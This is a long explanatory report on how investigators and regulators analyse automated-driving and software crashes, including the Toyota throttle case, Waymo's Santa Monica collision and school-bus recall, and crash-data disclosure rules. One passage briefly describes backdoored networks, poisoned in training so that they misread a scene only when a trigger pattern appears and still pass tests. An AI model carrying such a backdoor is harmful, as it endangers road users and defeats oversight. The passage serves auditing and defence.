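NASA ran three programs that scan code for common errors without executing it, as Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* describes. It also used model checking, which works through the possible states of a simplified version of the program. At its centre in Ohio, NHTSA then tried to find out whether the scenarios from this work could occur in real cars. NASA cautioned in its report that no single technique could reliably catch every vulnerability, according to a 2011 summary, *NHTSA-NASA Study of Unintended Acceleration in Toyota Vehicles*.

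In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Transportation quoted a NASA engineer as saying the team had found "no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large accelerations. Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, made the stronger claim that there was no electronic cause. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked with lawyers suing carmakers, objected that NASA had found ways for the throttle to open against the driver's command without the car storing a fault code.

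The engine computer ran several tasks at once, and a single bit of memory controlled whether each one ran. If that bit changed by accident, the task would stop. Barr concluded that this had happened to a task the court called Task X, because its real name was secret, and that the throttle had stayed open as a result. *Toyota's killer firmware*, a trade article on the testimony, says Toyota kept no backup copy of the data controlling the tasks or of the target throttle angle, and underestimated how much memory the program needed.

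The experts also criticised how Toyota had developed the software. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the program had more than 10,000 global variables, which any part of it could read or change, and that Toyota had not checked the code for the second processor, which came from a supplier. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. According to Koopman (2014), Toyota continued to deny that the system was flawed.

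The evidence that Task X caused this crash was weaker than the evidence of poor design. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) pointed out that the throttle would have been at idle if the driver's foot was already on the brake when the task stopped. The author's company has since worked for several carmakers, but the objection can be judged on its merits. The jury also heard an alternative theory, in which a second memory error set the throttle wide open. *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, said that nobody had reconstructed the crash in detail and that Barr's scenario was consistent with it, which does not prove the cause.

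The two reviews differed partly because NASA had less information. It did not examine the second processor, and it believed that the main processor's memory could detect and correct changed bits. At least the 2005 model lacked this protection, so Barr's mechanism was more plausible than NASA had reason to think. The reviews also applied different standards. NASA looked for evidence that electronics had caused the reported events, while a civil jury needs only to find a cause more likely than not. The software could have been unsafe without anyone being able to prove that it had caused a given crash. A record of which tasks were running and what throttle angle the software had commanded would have made the cause much easier to determine.

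### Why code says less about a learned model

Barr could read Toyota's code and work out what it would do. A neural network's code mainly specifies a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights determine whether the result is "pedestrian" or "vehicle". An investigator reading Uber's code could have found the one-second braking delay, because a programmer wrote it as a rule, but not the reason the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

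To test why the software acted as it did, investigators need the network's weights, its training data and the company's test results. With the weights, they can repeat the error and vary the scene, for example by removing the bicycle from the image to see whether the classification changes. If the training data contain few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, that could explain the error. To confirm it, the company would have to add such examples, retrain the network and see whether the error disappeared.

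Retraining can show what caused a model's behavior only if it changes one thing at a time. The Wisconsin model did much better after training on crash videos, but its designers had also made it give extra weight to the parts of the image around other road users. Comparing it with Vista and GEM therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the videos.

A faulty network can also pass its tests. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe how an attacker can alter the training data so that a network misreads a scene only when a particular pattern appears. The network passes ordinary tests because they don't contain the pattern. The researchers knew of no such attack on a real vehicle, but recommend giving a trusted outside auditor confidential access to the model's internals.

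Methods for explaining a network's decisions can narrow the search. A heat map marks the parts of an image that most affected the output, which might show that the software was responding to the bicycle and not the person. The map does not show why the network learned to do so. Some recent driving models also produce a written reason for each action, but that reason may not match the computation that controlled the car.

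Investigators can examine what a world model predicted would happen. The Wisconsin team drove a van towards a dummy pedestrian, then ran its own model and Vista on the recorded images to test whether each would brake or continue. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the team's model always chose to brake, while Vista did so only 30% of the time. In one example of Vista's predicted video, the dummy stayed at about the same distance even though the van was moving towards it. An investigator could trace the error to the prediction, but could not tell what in the network caused it. The trial covered only six low-speed runs, and a person drove the van throughout.

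Changing part of a model and observing the effect gives stronger evidence of cause. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, removing mechanisms one at a time from a simulated human driver that Waymo and Delft University of Technology had built. Without the gradual build-up of evidence that delays a reaction, the simulated driver avoided every collision in a test where real people often crashed. The researchers could interpret this result because they had designed each part for a known purpose.

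The parts of a trained network have no such labels. When the same team tested a learned model of driver behaviour, the model matched people poorly, and the team could only suggest likely reasons, including a lack of dangerous situations in the training data. Omeiza and colleagues noted in 2021 that most explanation research concerned single networks, whereas a car combines several systems. Carmakers are now moving towards one network that turns camera images into driving commands, which leaves investigators fewer intermediate results to check.

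### The Santa Monica collision

A Waymo car's collision with a child shows how much a simulation can depend on its assumptions. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph, past five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

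The crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The weather was clear and the road was dry. These facts are preliminary, and the NTSB has not given an impact speed or an opinion on how a human driver would have done.

Within days of the collision, Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child. It said its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, and it called the difference a demonstration of the car's safety benefit.

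The statement did not name the model, but a news article, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), says it was the predecessor of one the company introduced in June. That predecessor is NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. It estimates how long such a driver takes to respond to a surprising event. In simulated conflicts described by Waymo (2022), NIEON avoided 62.5% of crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

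A simple calculation shows how much the 14 mph figure depends on reaction time and starting speed. Suppose the driver and the Waymo both brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. The difference between hitting the child at 14 mph and at 6 mph then comes from braking about a quarter of a second earlier. Now suppose the driver takes one second to react and the child appears 8.8 metres ahead, the distance that gives Waymo's figure:

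| Driver's starting speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits the child at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Hits the child at about 8 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops about 80 cm short |

The real distance and reaction time may have been different, and the calculation does not include the child's movement. But it shows that driving slightly slower could matter as much as reacting faster. Waymo's comparison leaves out the effect of driving slower if its human driver also started at 17 mph, as appears likely.

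Koopman's main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* is that NIEON measures the response once a child is visible, but not whether the driver should have been more cautious beforehand. A careful driver would expect children to step out from between cars at drop-off time. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened its defect investigation, NHTSA also asks whether the car showed appropriate caution.

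Investigators also need to agree on the scene before they can simulate it. According to NHTSA's document, the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, drawing on video, describes a queue at a stop sign. Police said she crossed away from the crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. How much a careful driver should have slowed depends on which of these the driver could have seen.

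Waymo (2026) says its newer model, Reference Driver (ReD), can represent a person who slows down in anticipation. That could answer part of Koopman's objection, but the model may not yet suit this crash. Schumann and colleagues tested it only on conflicts between two vehicles, and left pedestrians stepping into the road and better handling of hidden road users to future work. They also set its parameters by hand. When they let the simulated driver consider ten times as many possible manoeuvres, its collision rate in one test fell from 82% to 52%. The designers therefore partly choose how competent the human benchmark is. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) likewise found that whether a crash counts as preventable depends strongly on the driver model.

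To check Waymo's claim, an outsider would need:

- the exact version of the human model, with its reaction time and braking strength
- the car's speed and braking up to the impact
- video showing when the child became visible, both to the car's sensors and from a driver's seat
- results for a range of starting speeds
- for any model with random elements, the spread of results over many runs

Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, asked Waymo to release its video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). The NTSB also has footage from a school surveillance camera, which could confirm the positions of the car and the child independently of Waymo. Waymo has released ReD's research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine the new model. But its January statement used the old model and gave only approximate speeds before braking and at impact, which isn't enough information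 to repeat the calculation.

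## Turning findings into fixes and checking that they work

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but federal law requires the transportation secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, with a timetable for acting or reasons for refusing. Companies have no such duty, so when the NTSB wrote to Ford in April 2026, it could only ask for a reply within 90 days. It added that the public can read all replies and that it would treat a reply marked confidential as no response.

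The board grades each reply and revises the grade as the work goes on. The main labels are:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open—Acceptable Response | The addressee is doing what the board asked, or plans to |
| Open—Unacceptable Response | The addressee has refused or is doing too little, but the board is still pressing |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The addressee has done the work |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The board has stopped pressing without getting what it asked for |
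| Superseded (added to a "Closed" label) | A newer recommendation has replaced this one |

Each year the board must also tell Congress which recommendations to the Department of Transportation it has closed as unacceptable, according to a summary of the law by PolicyRisk. Such publicity is the main pressure the board can apply.

### How often the board gets its way

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counted 1,396 recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the FAA since 2000. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. That share overstates refusals, because the board sometimes replaces a recommendation even when the recipient cooperated. Across all forms of transport, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 closed as acceptable in 2025 and nine as unacceptable, or 88% acceptable.

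There is less evidence for roads. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* lists six recommendations to NHTSA and its parent department, dating back to 2015, for which the board had graded the response unacceptable. In the Ford report of March 2026, the board closed five older recommendations on automated driving, three as unacceptable and two as acceptable. That is a worse record than the FAA's, but five recommendations on one subject are too few to give a rate for highway safety as a whole.

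Safety fixes in aviation can be delayed too. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the transportation secretary acted immediately on the board's urgent recommendations, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. But WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026) reports that six months after the final report made 50 recommendations, Homendy said the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the safety gaps.

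The board can close a recommendation as acceptable even if the fix does not exist yet. In 2020 it asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars (H-20-4). In 2026 it closed that recommendation as acceptable and superseded, and asked NHTSA for a more detailed version of the same requirement (H-26-4).

### The data recommendations of 2017

After the Williston crash, the board made three linked requests about data:

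| Recommendation | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand what the automation and the driver did in a crash, including how often and how long each acted |
| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles, and make the data readily available to investigators |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with the automation on |

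The second request depended on the first, so without a definition from the department, NHTSA had no benchmark to apply. NHTSA met part of the third in 2021, when its Standing General Order made companies report certain crashes, but it never required them to report mileage. In March 2026, more than eight years after making the requests, the board closed all three as unacceptable and superseded.

The replacements are H-26-2, on automatic crash notification, and H-26-3, on what Level 2 cars must record. H-26-3 specifies the data and is addressed only to NHTSA, so NHTSA does not have to wait for another body. The recommendation would put the data under Part 563, whose rule on download tools would largely meet the 2017 request for access. But it does not cover how often or for how long the driver and the automation acted, and none of the 2026 recommendations repeats the request for mileage. Without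 mileage, nobody outside a company can calculate whether a fault has become rarer since a fix.

### Recalls by software update

A recall is the formal way of correcting a safety defect in cars already on the road. NHTSA can order one, but manufacturers usually start recalls themselves, sometimes while the agency is investigating. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA, tell owners and provide a free remedy. If the fault is in software, the remedy may be a wireless update that doesn't require a trip to a garage.

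A software update can reach a whole fleet in days, whereas replacing a part often takes months. But an update is harder for outsiders to assess, because a new release may change many things at once and the car looks the same afterwards. A company that owns its fleet, as Waymo does, can finish the update before it files the recall.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency learned of this from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

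Most of the later reports came from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place. On 20 November the district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed and demanded that Waymo stop operating during the morning and afternoon school runs. Waymo refused. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office noted in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), that the district had documented 19 incidents, and asked whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall.

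Waymo filed a recall report covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explained that its software is designed to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A release dated 20 August had changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on. Engineers identified the problem in October and updated every affected vehicle between 5 and 17 November.

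The recall report answers some of the questions an outsider would need to ask about a software fix:

| What to check | Why it matters | What Waymo reported |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | They show which incidents the fix should have prevented | Driverless releases from 20 August 2025 until the release of 5 November |
| Evidence of the fault | If the diagnosis is wrong, the fix may not help | The explanation above, and 12 related traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November |
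| Test of the fix | The new software may fail in other conditions or cause a new fault | "Successful validation", without details |
| Repeat events before and after | They show whether the fix worked on the road | No rates for either period |

Some cars were still running the old software until 17 November, so the five violations after Waymo's letter do not prove that the fix failed. An investigator needs the software version in each incident to determine whether it did. The diagnosis also needs checking, because NHTSA thought there had probably been earlier incidents, and any that came before the August release would need another explanation.

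NHTSA had already asked for much of the missing evidence. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, covered the software version in each incident, the results of every relevant test and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Incidents are better measured per encounter than per mile, since most miles involve no school bus.

In early December the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. More violations followed. The district had counted 19 in roughly the first 13 weeks of the school year, or about 1.5 a week, and by mid-January its total had reached 24. The last five came over about eight weeks, of which roughly five were school weeks. At the earlier rate, five school weeks would have produced about seven violations. A drop from seven to five could easily be chance, so these early figures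 don't show whether the fix helped.

### The wrong answer in Austin

One of the January incidents had a different mechanism. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes it using video. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and three cars then passed the bus.

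The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle information or advice. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No" after a fourth car had passed. The Waymo then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed, and nobody was hit.

The December recall was meant to stop the software from prioritizing the bus's progress over staying still. In this case, the car stayed still until a human agent gave it a wrong answer. If that answer is why it moved, the recall could not have prevented the incident, even if the update worked perfectly.

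Waymo might then retrain its agents, but that would again correct only the latest error. Investigators also need to know why the car was unsure about a bus with flashing lights, what the agent could see and how quickly the agent had to answer. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the other cars passing the bus had prompted the car's question to the agent, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. It is also looking at other Austin incidents, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route.

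In the fault behind the recall, one wrong prediction by the software was enough to make the car leave, and on 12 January one wrong answer from a person seems to have been enough. Requiring the car to wait until its own sensors also showed the stop arm folded away would have protected against both errors, if the sensors read the arm correctly, though the car might sometimes get stuck behind a bus with a broken arm. In its first question to Waymo on 3 December, 40 days before the incident, NHTSA had asked when the software or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus.

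The case also weakens arguments for safety based on total mileage. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release introduced the fault that the company described. Koopman argues that miles driven with earlier software are weak evidence of how a changed version will behave. A company therefore needs to repeat its school bus tests even when a change seems unrelated to school buses.

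### NHTSA's second look

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the update made no difference. The August release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between the update's completion and the query. If 10 incidents had happened in those two months and 20 in the following year, two-thirds would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from five to fewer than two. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA is keeping the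 total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

Waymo says it has had no citations since March. This is useful evidence for Austin, where every bus has a camera that should catch most violations, but it is much weaker evidence for cities that rely on witnesses. The period also includes the summer holiday, when fewer school buses run.

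Waymo and Koopman disagree about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's claim that its cars were already better than people. Koopman roughly estimated that they broke the rule perhaps ten times as often. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, almost all by people, and five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January. But these counts leave out the human drivers who stopped, and a fair comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus.

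### Learning without accidents

Aviation also has ways of finding problems before they cause a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

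The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system because, unlike the FAA, NASA has no power to punish the people who report. ASRS staff remove identifying details, then put many of the reports in a public database. The FAA does not use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs.

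Routine flight-data monitoring fills part of that gap. An airline copies recorded data from ordinary flights and runs software that flags events such as an approach flown too fast. A gatekeeper, often a representative of the pilots' union, may contact the crew to ask what happened, while managers see only trends.

A single airline may have too few flights into an airport to tell whether a problem there comes from its own crews or from the airport's procedures. Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) has combined flight data and safety reports from many airlines with the FAA's records. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs the programme. Airlines can compare themselves with the average without seeing a competitor's data.

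Collecting data does not ensure that anyone acts on it. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB found that airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other more than 15,000 times in just over three years. The FAA had the data that would have revealed the pattern.

The nearest equivalent for roads is the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), which NHTSA and several carmakers set up in 2018. MITRE runs this programme too. The carmakers list the safety features in each car, and MITRE matches the lists to police crash reports from the states. Because it has data on millions of cars, PARTS can measure average effects well. In 2022 it found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about half as many crashes into the vehicle ahead as similar cars without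 them.

Police reports cover only crashes, however, and a list of features does not show whether the driver had switched one on. PARTS has no confidential reports from drivers or remote assistants, and no data from routine trips. Waymo says none of the incidents behind its school-bus recall involved a collision, so PARTS could not have detected the problem.

Waymo monitors its own fleet much as an airline does. The first event in its recall report, on 22 September 2025, came from that monitoring, and police had issued no citation for it. But the system serves only one company, and Koopman argues that the NTSB's investigation matters partly because it can pass on lessons that Waymo would otherwise keep secret.

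## What investigators, regulators and companies publish now

The NTSB publishes most of the evidence from an airliner crash, except for a few kinds of record that it must withhold by law. After a car crash, the public usually gets only a row in a spreadsheet, a regulator's letter, or whatever the company chooses to release.

### Evidence from aircraft

| Material | What the public gets |
|---|---|
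| Reports by the specialist groups | The full text, apart from personal details and trade secrets |
| Flight data recorder (FDR) | Graphs, and often the values behind them |
| Cockpit voice recorder (CVR) | A transcript of the relevant parts, but no audio |
| Cockpit video, if the aircraft had a camera | A written description of the relevant parts, but no footage |
| Interviews | Summaries or transcripts, in many dockets |
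| Staff drafts | Nothing; the public gets the version the board adopts |

Investigators can release flight data recorder data within days. A cargo plane flying for Amazon overran a runway in Miami on Sunday 6 September 2026, and five people died. By Wednesday, investigators had released recorder data that raised questions about the two pilots' actions, according to Rose's *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash* (2026). ABC7 Los Angeles' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reported no sign that the speed brakes or thrust reversers had deployed.

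49 USC 1114 forbids the board to publish any part of a cockpit voice or video recording, but requires it to publish whatever it considers relevant in the transcript. It must do so at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when most of the factual reports go into the docket. The statute also covers voice and video recorders in road vehicles, so the board may describe such footage in writing but not post it.

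A companion statute, 49 USC 1154, normally bars people from obtaining the recording or the unpublished parts of the transcript for a lawsuit. A judge who has reviewed the material in private may allow access if a fair trial would otherwise be impossible, but must restrict who sees or hears it.

Annex 13 protects more records than US law does. The protected records include witness statements, medical records, air traffic control recordings and investigators' opinions. A country may release these only if an authority it designates decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm, including harm to future investigations. The NTSB is more open and regularly puts interviews in the docket.

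### Cockpit voices recovered from a chart

In May 2026 the NTSB found that it had published cockpit audio by accident. UPS flight 2976 had crashed just after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025, killing 15 people. Investigators could not identify a high-pitched ringing on the cockpit recording, so to study it they made spectrograms, which chart the strength of each frequency in a sound over time, and put them in the docket.

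A spectrogram contains much of the information in the original sound. Software can treat the brightness of each point as the loudness of one frequency, add the frequencies together, and estimate the timing details that the chart leaves out. Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, suggested online that this might recover the pilots' voices. Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) describes how John McElhone, who makes electrical turbines and said he knew nothing about audio, reconstructed the recording in about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He didn't share his version, but other people posted theirs.

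The NTSB responded by taking its entire docket system offline on 21 May, according to Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026). This made the evidence from its road cases unavailable too. In *Docket Status*, the NTSB called the reconstructions "approximations" and said it was looking for solutions. By 30 May it had restored most dockets, including the one for UPS 2976, but 41 were still under review. Homendy urged social media companies to take the audio down.

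Michigan Public traces the ban on releasing audio to the crash of Delta flight 1141 in 1988. Shortly before take-off, the crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits, and the release of the tape embarrassed the pilots and the airline. But Manley, who is a pilot, thought the UPS crew sounded calmer and more professional in the audio than they had seemed in the transcript.

### Road crashes in public files

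The NTSB also opens dockets for the road crashes it investigates, but it investigates few of them. NHTSA publishes less detailed information about far more crashes.

For a defect investigation, NHTSA normally posts a summary when it opens the case, its letters to the company, and another summary when it closes the case. These documents can be specific. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it had found numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. When NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, it listed the numbers of the relevant crash reports so that anyone could look them up. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an NHTSA closing summary from March, lists about 2.4 million cars involved and names the investigator. But the agency may leave out an important figure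 if the company has claimed it as confidential, as it did with the count of Waymo's school-bus incidents.

Companies submit crash reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order (SGO). NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides them in three spreadsheets: one for ADS vehicles, one for Level 2 cars, and one for crashes where the company did not report which type of system was on. The agency updates them monthly. The contents are what the company submitted, except for redactions and five fields that NHTSA adds, such as a number linking reports of the same crash.

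NHTSA estimates in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it will receive 5,425 initial reports a year on ADS vehicles and 3,704 on Level 2 cars. The Level 2 figure is nearly six times the yearly average in the NTSB's count for 2021 to 2025. NHTSA based that estimate partly on growing use of Level 2 systems, and says it is consistent with the reports now arriving.

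Some commenters on NHTSA's order wanted independent checks on what companies report. NHTSA refused because checking would cause delays and add to the burden, and said it already compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. It also refused to collect mileage, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects and is not designed for comparing companies.

California has long published more about the companies it licenses. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) posts the collision reports that permit holders must file within ten days. It has also published yearly figures for test mileage and disengagements, when the automation gave up control or a test driver took over. Ordinary Level 2 cars do not appear in these files because they need no permit.

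### One crash report, item by item

In September 2026 a car ran into the back of a Waymo in Atlanta. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, reproduces the narrative that Waymo filed. Together with NHTSA's general rule on vehicle identification numbers, it gives this picture:

| Item | Public | Withheld |
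|---|---|---|
| Company and vehicle | Waymo, Jaguar I-Pace | Last six of the 17 characters in the vehicle's identification number |
| Date and time | September 2026, 3:46 a.m. | The day |
| Place | Atlanta, Georgia | The street names |
| Automation | Level 4 system, engaged | Nothing in the narrative |
| Events | The Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane; a passenger car moved into the lane and hit it from behind | Nothing beyond the street names |
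| Harm | Damage to the Waymo; a passenger in it alleged a moderate injury | Nothing |
| Reporting category | Request 2, the monthly category for less serious crashes | Nothing |

Waymo presumably expected more than $1,000 in damage, because a crash in which another car hits a stationary ADS vehicle belongs in the monthly reporting category only if the damage will probably exceed that amount. The category also implies that nobody went to hospital for treatment and no airbag deployed.

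The narrative does not give the other car's speed, and the SGO files contain no video or sensor data to check the narrative against. The missing day and street also make the police report harder to find. The Machine Record gives two NHTSA report numbers for the crash, so anyone looking for it in the spreadsheet should also search for the narrative's wording.

### How Waymo and Tesla differ

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items in a crash report from the public: the name or version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Once a company properly files a request, NHTSA keeps the item secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request, so a company can keep a narrative out of the public file until then even if its claim is weak.

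Tesla made that claim for every crash of its robotaxis. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla was the only ADS operator to do so, while Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility filed detailed public accounts. In spring 2026, Tesla released all 17 narratives. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automation was not at fault in most of them, but found some of the others concerning.

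Tesla's later reports have included narratives too. In September 2025 a Tesla in Austin turned into a car-park entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph, and eight months later another did the same in Dallas. An outsider would have had little chance of noticing the repetition without the narratives. However, the 17 narratives Tesla released concern only its robotaxis, and most of the company's reports to NHTSA are about Level 2 cars.

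Both companies also publish their own safety statistics. Waymo reports the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, compares their crash rates in each city with estimates for human drivers, and offers the data for download. Tesla publishes the average distance driven between collisions with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in use, next to a figure for US drivers overall. In a letter to NHTSA on 16 June, Senator Markey's office (2026) said Tesla's data had "serious statistical problems". The letter also quoted former Tesla employees who had labelled video from customers' cars and had seen the cars nearly hit children. These accounts show that failures happened, but not how often. Neither company routinely publishes the logs of its crashes.

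### Legal grounds for withholding

Three kinds of information account for most of the gaps in federal files:

- **Trade secrets** are facts that are valuable because competitors do not know them, such as how a company's software plans a turn.
- **Confidential business information** is broader, and includes commercial details that a company keeps private.
- **Personal data** covers anything that could identify someone, which is why NHTSA removes the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number.

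The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, has exemptions for all three. Officials who disclose trade secrets without authority can face prosecution. NHTSA judges companies' confidentiality claims under a regulation called Part 512. The agency says these rules prevent it from giving redacted material even to state governments, some of which had raised concerns about access.

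In 2019, the Supreme Court made business information easier to withhold. It held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that such information can count as confidential if its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government on an assurance of privacy. The owner no longer has to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. NHTSA cites this case in the SGO and tells companies that they have no assurance of privacy for anything except the three items. Much of the rest is the kind of information that police reports already make public.

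The NTSB has more freedom to publish trade secrets. Under 49 USC 1114, it may do so to protect health and safety, normally after telling the owner and hearing any objections.

### Waymo v. California DMV

Waymo went to court in January 2022 to keep parts of a permit application secret. It had applied to the California DMV a year earlier to deploy its cars, and had marked the application and its answers to follow-up questions as confidential. In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the records. Waymo supplied redacted copies, the requester challenged some of the redactions, and Waymo withdrew a few. The DMV then said it would release everything unless a court ordered it not to.

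The disputed passages covered how the cars carry out basic driving tasks and how they interact with Waymo's support staff. The remote agent in Austin gave the wrong answer during one such interaction.

In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), Judge Shelleyanne Chang of Sacramento County Superior Court granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, which blocked release of the records until a full trial. California lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice, and Chang had no evidence of either. She found that releasing the records could do Waymo great harm and that nobody had shown any harm from waiting.

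However, nobody had argued for disclosure. The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never joined the case, which Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) described as a key factor in the result. The decision therefore gives little indication of how a court would rule if a requester produced evidence that secrecy was hiding a danger. It also concerned a permit application, not crash data, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. Even so, the law firm O'Hagan Meyer's *Superior court decision provides roadmap for protecting trade secret information* (2022) presented it as a guide for other companies that give secrets to state agencies.

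### Proposals for a public database

Two bills in Congress would change what the public learns about automated vehicles. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), which Representative Latta introduced in February, would create a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. congress.wiki's *AV Safety Data Act* summarises the other. They compare with the present order as follows:

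| | SGO now | SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | AV Safety Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | ADS and Level 2 | ADS only | ADS and some driver assistance |
| Deadline | Five days after notice for serious crashes, monthly for others | 30 days after the crash or 10 days after notice, whichever is later | Monthly |
| Crashes with only minor damage | Many of those involving ADS vehicles | No | No |
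| Mileage | No | Every quarter, for five years | Every month, by model, software version, road type and location |
| Unplanned stoppages | No | No | Yes |

The SELF DRIVE Act would make the repository's data public, but companies could still claim confidentiality under Part 512. State transport agencies would get access to crash information if they kept it confidential. The SGO would no longer apply to ADS vehicles, and states could no longer require their own reports of the crashes the act covers.

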